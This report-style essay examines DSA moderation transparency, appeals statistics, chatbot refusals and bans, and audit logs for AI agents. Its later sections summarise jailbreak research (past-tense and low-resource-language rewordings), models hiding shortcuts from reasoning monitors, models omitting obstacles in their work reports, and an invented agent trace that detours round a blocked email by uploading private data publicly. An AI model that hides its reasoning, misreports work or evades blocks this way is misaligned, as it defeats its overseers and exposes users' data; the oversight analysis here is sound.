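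When the Commission has described its evidence, it has named sources other than the database. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*, it examined company documents, tested the search tool and interviewed experts when it investigated TikTok's ad archive. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission based its findings about scam ads on Meta's answers to its questions, public evidence and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, among other material. "Public evidence" could include the database, and the full decisions may cite statements of reasons that the announcements leave out. But if the database had been central to a case, the Commission would probably have mentioned it in at least one summary.

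The annual risk assessments that very large platforms must write have been more useful to the Commission than the log. It noted that the risk from scam ads had stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four assessments. In the November case against TikTok, officials said the company had itself identified some of the problems but had not analysed them properly (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). A company that describes the same danger in successive assessments has admitted that it knew about it, whereas stock explanations in the log, such as "this content was determined to violate terms of use", contain no such admission.

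### Meta's commitments on complaints

The case closest to the beekeeper's problem ended on 30 November 2026, when the Commission made Meta's promises binding. In October 2025 it had preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content and did not let users give reasons or evidence when appealing moderation decisions.

Meta has four months to change its reporting and appeal procedures, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Users will reach the option to report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. They will choose from common categories, such as fraud, instead of giving a legal explanation, and Meta will remove prompts that urge them to consult a lawyer first. People who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files. For example, a beekeeper could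 explain that a bee smoker burns pine needles, not tobacco, and attach a photograph.

These changes give users a better form for answering Meta but do not require Meta to tell them more, so someone who receives a stock sentence may still have to guess what to answer. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored tracks online censorship, wants to know who at Meta will examine the files and how much of that work software will do. The group documented more than 700 cases across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries, and says account holders have mostly failed to get redress under the DSA. Dimitratou's comments appear in Ströbele Romero (2026), *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

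Meta's new reporting form, which will separate reports of illegal content more clearly from complaints about its own rules, may also affect the log. Facebook's form for NetzDG complaints was hard to find, which kept its reported count low. An easier form should have the opposite effect, so the number of decisions Meta attributes to outside notices could rise in 2027 even if users post no more illegal content.

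Meta's records are not under investigation. The Commission told netzpolitik.org that it has no open proceedings on Meta's content moderation or complaint routes, but that closing them did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content. An inquiry into how Meta treats political content continues, and it could involve statements of reasons if Meta demoted particular posts rather than reducing the visibility of political content as a whole.

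### Auditors and the December 2026 workshop

Auditors have checked the log unevenly. EY abstained on Meta's statements because the Commission was investigating. The moderation proceedings are now closed, so a future auditor may no longer have that reason.

Even a clearly negative audit does not force a company to change. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, and that Pornhub again refused to check ages across its site. An auditor who found false entries in the log would have no more power than FTI did to make the company fix them.

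The most direct official response to the researchers' findings was a workshop the Commission held on 2 December 2026 with very large platforms, search engines and the national regulators that enforce the DSA. Its summary, *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026), lists the topics: the format of the transparency reports, the category labels, the quality of the data and inconsistencies between the reports and the database. The Commission said the data must be "complete, accurate and comparable", and participants said they were willing to cooperate. The Commission did not announce a deadline for corrections or any enforcement step.

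A workshop is a sensible way to settle what "partially automated" means, but it does little to explain the millions of actions that X reported and never logged. X can count those actions itself, and the Commission can send a formal request for information asking why they are missing from the log.

### What appeals reveal

Users have had more success outside the log. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of the DSA's certified out-of-court bodies. People and organisations in the EU can ask it to review decisions by Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. They can challenge decisions to remove a post and also decisions to leave one up, which never enter the database.

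*Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) summarises the results from the Centre's own report. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Centre received more than 24,000 complaints, about half of them within its remit. It issued more than 10,000 decisions but could examine the disputed content in only just under 3,000 cases, because the platform did not hand it over in the others. In more than 7,000 cases, about 70% of the decisions, the user therefore won by default.

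In the cases it did examine, the Centre disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, which comes to more than 1,700 wrong decisions. The results varied by type of case:

| Decision under review | Share the Centre found wrong |
|---|---|
| Left reported content up | 63% |
| Left reported hate speech up | 70% |
| Left reported content on violence and crime up | 75% |
| Removed content | 52% |
| Removed content about restricted goods and services | 65% |
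| Suspended a Facebook or Instagram account | About a third |

The row on restricted goods probably includes a post about a bee smoker that a platform mistook for tobacco. The Centre could tell whether such a removal was right because it saw the post, which readers of the database cannot see.

These percentages don't measure how often platforms get decisions wrong, because people mostly appeal when they believe they have a case. Suppose a network removes a million posts and 10,000 of the removals are wrong, an error rate of 1%. If one in 100 of the wronged users appeals, and one in 10,000 of the others, the appeals body receives 100 justified complaints and 99 unjustified ones, so it finds the network wrong in about half its cases. The result would be the same if 100,000 of the removals were wrong and one in 100 of the wronged users appealed, along with one in 900 of the others. A success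 rate of 50% can therefore occur with an error rate of 1% or 10%, and the Centre does not know how many users never appealed.

Civil society organisations also influence the mix of cases. They brought those behind more than 1,000 of the hate speech decisions, and may have picked clear examples. Platforms affect the mix too, because they decide which content to hand over. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended accounts. If it chose cases it expected to win, that would help explain why users won only a third of those cases.

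The defaults should also be counted separately. Counting them as platform errors would raise the users' success rate from 59% to about 88%, even though nobody had reviewed the content in most of those cases. They are better evidence that platforms often fail to take part than that the platforms' decisions were wrong.

Platforms lose little by not taking part, because the Centre's decisions do not bind them. Organisations had obtained about 1,000 decisions on hate speech, and the Centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. A user can therefore get an independent body to agree that the platform was wrong and still see no change.

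### The dispute over the log's value

The argument for the log is that it makes platforms "observable", a term Papaevangelou and Votta use in their study of the database. Outsiders can follow moderation decisions as platforms report them, instead of waiting for a company to summarise its own conduct. This has helped them find contradictions. They could check X's claim in the database that it used no automation because X had to make the claim publicly and in a fixed format. For the same reason, they could see that actions were missing at LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube.

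There is much less evidence that platforms change their behavior when they are observed. X was still logging almost no automation in late 2025, two years after researchers first noticed this. The Commission's July 2025 changes made later contradictions easier to find, but companies could leave them uncorrected.

In a harsher criticism, Kaushal and colleagues warned in 2024 that platforms could use the database strategically to appear compliant when their explanations were insufficient. The results fit this warning well, since platforms filled in the form with stock sentences and X passed its audit despite its contradictory entries. But strategic use implies intent, and there is little evidence of that. Neglect would also explain the entries, and it would continue as long as nobody penalized it.

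The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an industry-linked US think tank, criticised the log in October 2025, concluding that platforms were wasting time and resources on statements that provided little transparency. Its *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* found that nearly 90% of the 57.4 million decisions from 31 July 2024 fell into "scope of platform service", the catch-all category of the time.

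However, ITIF did not ask for less logging. It wanted the Commission to abolish the catch-all, separate illegal speech from harmful speech, and make platforms record whether a restriction also applied outside the EU. The last change would fill a gap, because the territory field covers only European countries. ITIF also mistakenly said the database had no data on whether a platform had enforced the law or its own terms, and asked for a field to show this. The required field for the ground already does. ITIF would have had a stronger case that this field is unreliable, since Amazon filed breaches of German packaging law under its own terms.

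ITIF gives no figure for the cost of logging. Each entry probably costs a large platform very little, because software fills in the form. Better explanations would cost more, especially where a person has to write them, so cost is a stronger objection to requiring good records than to the current log.

A related worry is that transparency rules encourage platforms to remove too much. ITIF raises over-removal as a danger of the DSA as a whole, not of the log. It cites a 2024 report by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, which found that between 87.5% and 99.7% of deleted comments in its samples from France, Germany and Sweden were legal. Legal comments can still break a platform's rules, so those figures do not show how many comments were deleted because of the law, let alone because of its logging requirement.

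Taken alone, the duty to give reasons should slightly discourage removals, because a platform must submit a statement to the database when it removes a post but not when it leaves one up. Logging could still encourage removals if platforms feared that submitting few statements would look negligent, and researchers did treat X's low count as suspicious. Nobody has measured either effect. The Appeals Centre's cases cannot settle the question, but in them platforms made many mistakes both in removing posts and in leaving them up, and did somewhat worse on the latter.

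## Refusals, blocks and bans by AI services

When a social network removes a post, someone with access to the post can check the decision. A chatbot mostly restricts people by not writing something, so there is no removed item for an outsider to examine, and sometimes no clear moment of decision to log.

### What a service can do with an unwelcome question

Suppose the beekeeper asks a chatbot how hot oxalic acid must be to vaporise, and what it gives off if it overheats. Beekeepers use the vapour to kill varroa mites, which infest honeybees, and the fumes can hurt people's lungs, so both halves of the question are sensible. A safety system might still react to the idea of vaporising an acid. The service could then do any of these things:

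| Event | Who or what decides | What the beekeeper sees |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model, as it writes its reply | An apology, perhaps with a reason |
| Partial answer | The model | Safety advice without the temperature, possibly with no sign of the omission |
| Block | A classifier separate from the model | A stock notice, or a reply that breaks off |
| Switch to another model | Routing software | A reply from the other model, perhaps unannounced |
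| Ended conversation | The model or a separate system | A closed chat |
| Warning | Software that counts suspected violations | A message about the rules |
| Account ban | Software, staff or both | Loss of access and an appeal form |
| Report to the police or another outsider | Usually staff, after software raises an alert | Possibly nothing |

Refusals and partial answers are the hardest to log because the model produces them as ordinary text. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes training its model, Claude, to develop judgement instead of memorising a list of banned topics. That should help Claude recognise a beekeeper's question, but it also means that a refusal may not correspond to any numbered rule. In August 2025, OpenAI began training its models to give as much safe help as they can on risky subjects, where they might previously have refused outright.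 The beekeeper would probably prefer such a reply, but might not realise that it leaves something out.

Blocks are easier to log because a classifier produces a result at a definite time. Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each a version of Claude that looks for one type of violation while the main conversation continues. Model switches and ended conversations are also distinct events. In September 2025, OpenAI started moving some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model and said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. In August 2025, Anthropic let two Claude models end chats in rare cases of persistent abuse, though the user could start a new one immediately.

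OpenAI's DSA report for 2024 describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings. Staff typically reviewed violations that could lead to termination, and a person handled any appeal. Users aren't guaranteed an explanation, since the company "may notify" them with details and reasons, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, the company can ban users for reasons that include repeatedly violating its usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location and breaching its terms of service. Banned users can log in to appeal, but Anthropic does not promise in this document to tell them which reason applied. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, which locks out members whose own accounts are in good standing.

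Reports to outsiders can have the most serious consequences. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its reviewers might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not then referring self-harm cases. Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU child-safety initiative, describes another OpenAI feature, for adults as well as teenagers, that would alert a "trusted contact". A log that recorded all of these events as "safety action taken" would not distinguish a withheld temperature from a call to the police.

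### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot in the DSA's strictest tier (Stanciuc, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, 2026). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold.

That number covers only the EU users of ChatGPT's search function, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and can return results "in any format". The Commission therefore called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, in a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

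Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Next Web describes it as limited to the parts that retrieve information, not the conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate the functions. They also point out that OpenAI must assess risks from its service's "related systems", which could include the chat function. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* explains that the Commission can investigate such systems too. For risk assessment, the broader reading is more convincing because the law requires OpenAI to consider users' mental well-being, which it could hardly do by studying web searches alone.

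Reports also differ on when the new duties begin. Stanciuc gives the end of November 2026, while *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) gives the end of December. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as four months after notification, "i.e. by January 2027". Article 33(6) also sets a four-month period, so the November date cannot be right. If OpenAI was notified on the day of the announcement, the period ends on 31 December.

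OpenAI will then have to assess systemic risks every year, reduce them, undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish a repository of its ads. None of these duties requires a record of each refusal. They could still produce information about refusals, because Article 34 lists freedom of expression and information among the rights at risk and content moderation systems among the factors to examine. A vetted researcher could also request refusal data to study such a risk.

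The same duties do not apply to Claude. Anthropic calculated that its EU user numbers for the six months to October 2025 were well below the 45 million threshold.

### Whether Article 17 reaches a refusal

Article 17 requires only hosting services to give users a statement of reasons, whether or not they have been designated. Husovec leaves open whether search engines count as hosting services.

Parts of ChatGPT clearly resemble a hosting service. Users can build customised versions of it, called GPTs, and offer them in a public store. If OpenAI removed a GPT from the store for breaking its rules, it would be restricting something a user had provided, so Article 17 should apply. A ban for uploading forbidden material also fits the article well.

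An ordinary refusal does not fit Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act well. The article covers restrictions that a service imposes because "the information provided by the recipient" is illegal or against its terms. When a service refuses to answer, it withholds only its own text. The user's question stays on the screen, and nobody else was going to see it anyway.

Article 17 of the DSA is better read as not covering ordinary refusals. Husovec treats it as a closed list, narrower than the DSA's definition of content moderation, and covering refusals would require a formal statement whenever a model declined a request for breaking the rules. The wording still leaves room for the beekeeper's lawyer to argue that the question is information a user provided, that ChatGPT stores it in the chat history, and that refusing to answer suspends the service "in part".

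Other interventions are harder to classify. Husovec counts blocking access to a service, suspending rights on it and reducing its speed as service restrictions. Disabling a chatbot user's file uploads for a week after a suspicious question would look like suspending a right. Moving a user to a weaker model resembles reducing the speed. The Commission's announcement of ChatGPT's designation doesn't address either case.

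Anthropic takes a narrow view of what it must report under the DSA. It says that the law covers only some aspects of Claude.ai, its chat service, and that its trained safety protections also apply to the aspects the law does not cover. In its DSA report, Anthropic describes those protections as background and does not present refusals as content moderation decisions.

Article 14 also requires an intermediary service to describe in its terms any restrictions on the information users provide, including the use of algorithms, and to apply those restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". The beekeeper could learn the general policy from those terms, but not why the service applied it to this question.

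Article 18 requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Husovec calls the range of possible crimes "almost unworkable". The article does not require the service to tell the user about a report, or to record a decision not to make one. An overseer would need records of both reports and decisions not to report to judge whether the service reports too much or too little.

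Users may also want to report an answer that the model should have refused. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the campaign group CCDH used the account of a simulated 13-year-old in Dublin to report harmful ChatGPT content through OpenAI's EU form, and received a response to one report. Article 16 requires a hosting service to acknowledge notices of illegal content and explain its decision, but content about self-harm or eating disorders may be harmful without being illegal. Twenty reports from one account cannot establish a general response rate, but they show that even someone who uses the official form may not learn what the company decided.

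### What the companies publish

Anthropic publishes the clearest series on bans. It has released four half-yearly sets of figures:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
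| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The first three rows come from Anthropic's earlier pages for late 2024, early 2025 and late 2025, and the last from Anthropic (2026). In the first half of 2026, bans rose almost eightfold from the previous period, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Appeals grew in line with bans, so the main change was that the share of appeals that succeeded about tripled.

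A new detection system may have made more mistakes, or Anthropic may have reviewed appeals more generously. Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

A broader definition of a ban is a less likely cause of the jump. In its 2025 pages for the first two periods, Anthropic referred only to violations of its usage policy. It had already added its terms of service and its policy on supported regions in the figures for late 2025, before the large increase.

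As with social media decisions, the share of appeals that succeed is not an error rate for all bans. The only firm figure is the 42,000 bans the company itself reversed.

Anthropic does not give the total number of accounts alongside the bans, so readers cannot calculate what share it closed. It also does not break the bans down by reason, so the 11.4 million bans could include a small number of dangerous users and a very large number of people who signed up from a country it doesn't support. An overseer interested in safety would draw different conclusions from the two groups.

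Outside reviewers could test some of these decisions, but only if they could read the underlying conversations. In its *Transparency Report* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe, a social media appeals body, again urges platforms to send it the content it needs. A similar body for chatbots would have the same problem when reviewing a ban over a private conversation.

OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse reports, in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The page also counts government requests for data, but not refusals, bans or referrals that OpenAI made to the police on its own initiative.

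Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the same period. Its three categories add up to 14,825, which leaves 254 reports unexplained. Readers can find this small gap only because the company published the categories as well as the total.

OpenAI reports account restrictions in the EU through the DSA's standard spreadsheets. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company files warnings to users under "suspension" of the service. If OpenAI warned 100 people and later closed five of their accounts, the spreadsheet could show 100 suspensions and five terminations, although 95 people never lost access. OpenAI also counts each measure separately when it takes several against one piece of content.

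OpenAI also revealed little about how accurate its automated moderation was. In its 2024 report, it said that a new moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test, but without the starting score, readers cannot tell how well the new model performed.

Google publishes detailed figures under the EU Digital Services Act, but not for its chatbot, Gemini. The tables in its *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) cover Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube. Google's *European Union Digital Services Act Resolution Options* describes an out-of-court option that is likewise limited to services that count as online platforms.

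None of these publications gives the number of requests a model refused or the number it received on the same subject, so a company could double its refusals of chemistry questions without changing any figure described here.

### Whether similar requests get similar answers

Outsiders can investigate refusals without a log by sending models matched questions. They can also see the cases in which the system did not restrict anything, which are missing from the DSA database.

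Small changes in wording can determine whether a model refuses a request. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025) rewrote 100 harmful requests as questions about how people used to do the same thing. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 1% of the original requests. With up to 20 rewordings of each, it complied at least once for 88%. Repeated attempts inflate the second figure, because even a method that works one time in ten will usually succeed within 20 tries, but a single rewording worked more than half the time.

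Refusals have also depended on the language of the request. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. At least one translation got past the safeguards for 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. Companies have since replaced both of these models, so neither percentage describes current services. Translating the same request is still the right way to find out whether the beekeeper would get a better answer in English than in Slovenian.

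For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused 36% of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3%. This is strong evidence that the models treat the subject differently, but it does not show why. Possible causes include legal requirements, the companies' own choices and the text the models learned from.

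In *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same task from opposing political viewpoints. It reported that two Claude models refused 3% and 5% of requests. Comparing refusals within pairs is more informative than the overall rates, because a model with a 5% refusal rate might refuse 5% of requests from each side, or 10% from one side and none from the other. The main grader was a Claude model, so an independent repetition would be stronger evidence.

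Researchers choose the questions in these tests, and real users may ask very different ones. A log could show which subjects people actually have trouble with, and researchers could then build matched pairs around those subjects.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

If a model refuses the beekeeper's question and says "this could produce toxic fumes", that sentence may not describe what caused the refusal, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text. Copying the sentence into a log is the obvious way to record the reason, but the log may therefore record the wrong one.

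Researchers can test a model's stated reason for refusing when they control the cause of the refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports a pattern of internal activity in 13 open models that largely controlled whether they refused. Removing the pattern made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In one example, the researchers' intervention caused a model to refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, and the model offered a justification for refusing.

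*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where a model changed its answer to a multiple-choice question to match an added hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. These percentages may not apply to refusals, which the study didn't test, but they are reason enough not to accept a model's explanation as a record of the cause.

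If a separate classifier blocks a reply and the user asks why, the main model may have no information about the classifier's decision. The model can still produce a plausible explanation, just as the platform's template could produce a sentence about tobacco promotion after a classifier reacted to the word "smoker".

A log should therefore store the explanation shown to the user separately from the evidence about the cause. For a block, the evidence would include which classifier acted and on which text. For a refusal, the company could rerun the question many times with and without the detail that the model cited as its reason. If the refusals stopped when the detail was removed, that would support the stated reason. If they continued at the same rate, something else must have been enough to cause them. The CFPB similarly said that lenders must be able to check their after-the-fact explanations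 of a credit model.

### Volume, privacy and attackers

Logging refusals would produce a large but manageable number of records. Suppose ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU search users each sent ten messages a week and the service refused 1% of them. That would be about 2.3 million refusals a day, less than a tenth of the about 26 million statements a day that platforms submit to the DSA database. AI agents' actions need their own records, which would add to the total.

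Identifying refusals would be harder than storing them. A refusal is just text, so a company would probably use another model to find it. If 100 of 10,000 replies were refusals, a detector that was right 99% of the time for both refusals and other replies would flag 99 refusals and 99 of the 9,900 normal answers. Half the entries in the log would be wrong. Partial answers would make this worse because people may disagree about whether a cautious reply left out something important.

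Privacy is a stronger objection. Most of the posts that platforms remove were meant for an audience, whereas people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A reviewer usually needs to see the user's question to judge whether a refusal was right, and even a specific reason for the refusal can reveal that question. For example, "Refused because the user asked how to hide a pregnancy from her employer" would explain the decision well, but publishing it would disclose what she asked.

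Governments already ask AI companies for users' conversations. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for content and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. It received 146 content requests in the first half of 2026. Anthropic received two in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. These requests are very few relative to the number of users, but a log of refused questions would give investigators a list of people whose questions software had flagged as suspicious, including many who had innocent reasons for asking.

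Companies may already keep the conversations for other reasons, so a refusal log might not create new personal data. But it could make sensitive material much easier to search and might keep it for longer. A public version would therefore have to leave out the questions, as the DSA database leaves out the posts, and would have the same limitations.

The objection about attackers has some force, depending on how much detail the service reveals. Anyone probing a safeguard can already see that a request failed. If the service also reveals that a classifier blocked the request with a score just above its threshold, the attacker learns which part of the system to work on and how close the attempt came to succeeding. As the past-tense experiment shows, the next attempt may take little effort. Naming the general rule reveals much less, because companies already publish their usage policies. The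 service could tell the user which rule applied and how to appeal, and keep the exact trigger in a restricted record for auditors.

That compromise works less well for the most dangerous subjects, where even knowing which questions are permitted and which are forbidden can help an attacker. On those subjects, a company can reasonably give users a stock sentence, but that risk doesn't justify keeping equally vague records for its auditor.

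### Two records of one refusal

The beekeeper's question about oxalic acid could appear in a log in either of these forms. The two records, the rule and the test results are all invented.

| Field | Boilerplate | Specific record |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Safety action | Full refusal |
| Rule | Usage policy | Rule 3.1, help with producing toxic gases |
| Deciding component | Automated system | The main model; the classifiers had allowed the question |
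| Evidence type | Not stated | Wording of this question only; no stated intent to harm and no earlier warnings |
| Reason shown to the user | "I can't help with that" | "I can't help with producing toxic gas" |
| Test of the reason | None | 18 refusals in 20 reruns; one in 20 without the part about overheating |
| Appeal | Not stated | Open for six months; a person decides |
| Result of appeal | No field | Reversed after four days, because the user was asking how to avoid the fumes |

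The boilerplate record is true, and it would pass an automatic check for empty fields unless the form required the missing information. But the beekeeper could not use it to challenge the refusal, and an auditor could not tell it apart from the record of a refusal to help a poisoner.

With the specific record, the beekeeper can explain that they asked about the gas in order to avoid it, and the company's engineers can see that they need to correct the main model rather than the classifiers. The type of evidence also matters, because a refusal based on the wording of one question deserves less confidence than one that follows an explicit threat. If hundreds of records showed the same error, an auditor could ask why the model kept treating questions about avoiding a gas as requests to make it.

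Such a record takes more resources to produce than the boilerplate. The test alone requires 40 extra runs of the model for each refusal, so a company that applied it to all 2.3 million refusals in the earlier example would need about 90 million runs a day. Reserving the test for appeals and a small selection of other cases is more realistic. The rule, the deciding component, the evidence type and the route of appeal take fewer resources to include, because the company could build them into the system that handles the refusal.

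## Actions by AI agents and the systems that stop them

An AI agent can send an email, delete a file or spend money before anyone has read what it wrote. To judge afterwards whether it should have, an overseer needs a record that runs from the user's instruction to the result, including anything that stopped the agent on the way. Different programs may write parts of that record, and how far the overseer can trust it depends largely on which program wrote which part.

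### One task from instruction to halt

Suppose the beekeeper is also secretary of a local beekeepers' association and asks an agent to email October's varroa report to a veterinary inspector. The report is a large file full of photographs, and it lists the members' home addresses. An invented record of the task might look like this:

| Time | Event | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Instruction | "Email the October mite report to the inspector" | Agent software |
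| 09:00:02 | Permission | May read the reports folder; may send a file only to a recipient the beekeeper approves | Permission server |
| 09:00:15 | Tool call | Open the October report | Agent software |
| 09:00:16 | Result | File opened, 48 megabytes | Agent software |
| 09:01:10 | Approval | Beekeeper approves sending this file to the inspector's address | Permission server |
| 09:01:12 | Tool call | Send the email with the report attached | Agent software |
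| 09:01:13 | Result | Rejected, attachment too large | Mail gateway |
| 09:01:40 | Tool call | Upload the report to a public file-sharing site | Agent software |
| 09:01:41 | Monitor alert | Destination outside the permission | Monitor |
| 09:01:41 | Halt | Upload blocked before any data left; task paused until the beekeeper responds | Network gateway |

A tool call is the model's request for other software to do something. The agent software, which developers call a harness, carries out these requests, returns the results to the model and usually writes the log.

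An overseer who read only the last row would learn just that a safety system had stopped an upload. The earlier rows show that the beekeeper had approved sending this file to this inspector, that the email failed for an ordinary reason, and that the agent then tried an upload that would have put the members' addresses on a public site. The safety system was right to stop it, but the agent's mistake looks like a careless workaround rather than an attempt to steal data, and the engineers who have to fix it need to know which it was.

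The approval is the easiest entry to misread. If it said only "approved", a reader might think it covered the upload too, so it has to name the file and the recipient. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is drafting rules for agents' permissions and audit records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that the draft's seven minimum fields include the action an agent requested but omit details such as the recipient. A log could therefore meet that minimum without recording where an email went.

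A halt entry also has to show what happened before the halt took effect. "Task stopped" would be accurate even if half the file had already reached the public site. The log should also include alerts that staff dismiss. Otherwise, a monitor that raised 50 alerts, 49 of them false, would appear to have made a single, correct decision. Even a full count of halts would be a poor way to rank agents, as takeovers were for self-driving cars, because the number depends on how hard the tasks are and how early somebody steps in.

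### The log, the reasoning and the report to the user

The table is an event log, a list of what the software did and when. An agent typically produces two other accounts of the same task. One is its written reasoning, the text a model generates while it works, which here might include "The attachment is too large, so I'll share a link." The other is its final message to the user, perhaps "The October report is ready for the inspector." That sentence is true, but the beekeeper could easily think it means the inspector has the report.

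An overseer might turn to the agent's reasoning because the event log doesn't record why the agent tried the upload. But the experiments with hints in multiple-choice questions showed that models do not always mention what influenced them. Training can make these omissions worse. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who had monitored the run by counting mentions of shortcuts would have reported a large improvement. Google used this example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

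An AI agent's conduct can improve while its reports of finished work get worse. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce these omissions. A user who relied on the models' reports might still have trusted the better-behaved models too much.

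A careful reader with the whole record cannot fully make up for this. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the records of programming tasks that agents had carried out and asked what had gone wrong in each. The models named the fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs. They also had to quote the passages they relied on and label which ones rested on something other than the agent's own words. All three overestimated the share of passages with such independent support, by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. Although they usually found the fault, they often relied on the agent's own account and labelled it as independent evidence.

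### What a hash chain can show

An obvious way to make a log more trustworthy is to stop anyone from changing it afterwards. A hash chain helps with this. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in a hash chain each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before it:

fₙ = h(fₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

In a simplified example, each entry is the number of files an agent sent in an hour. The fingerprint starts at 0. Each new entry is added to 7 times the previous fingerprint, and the last two digits of the sum become the new fingerprint.

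| | First hour | Second hour | Third hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 12 files, fingerprint 12 | 5 files, fingerprint 89 | 30 files, fingerprint 53 |
| Somebody later changes the 5 to a 6 | 12 files, fingerprint 12 | 6 files, fingerprint 90 | 30 files, fingerprint 60 |
| The software never records the second hour | No change | No entry | 30 files, fingerprint 14 |

If somebody changes the 5 but leaves the old fingerprints, the fingerprints no longer match the entries. If a more careful forger recalculates them all, the log ends in 60 instead of 53. That forgery fails only if somebody outside the organisation has kept the original 53, which auditors call a checkpoint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has a practical way to find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

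The method fails in the last row because 14 is the correct fingerprint for a log that never contained the second hour. An outsider who kept a checkpoint would have kept 14, and every later test would match it.

Dai and colleagues tested this on aider, a real agent program. They added a hash chain to its log and made aider write false logs in 28 runs, leaving out one of the model's replies in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. All 28 logs passed verification. The method worked as intended, since nobody had changed the logs after aider wrote them, but a buyer who sees "tamper-proof log" may expect its contents to be accurate too.

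Hash chains are nevertheless a common proposal for agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a draft internet standard for audit logs that uses them, with optional digital signatures. The paper also proposes publishing checkpoints on a blockchain, which would make it much harder to rewrite a log in secret but would not add actions that the agent software did not record.

Records can omit an agent's actions even when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used research program, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three in one reply, the program rejects the reply and requests a single call, but the saved record contains neither the reply nor the rejection. In a set of 28 unmodified runs, Dai and colleagues found that 19 records lacked tool calls the model had made, though each record looked complete. Such gaps were less common overall. Of 365 unaltered records from five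 programs, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

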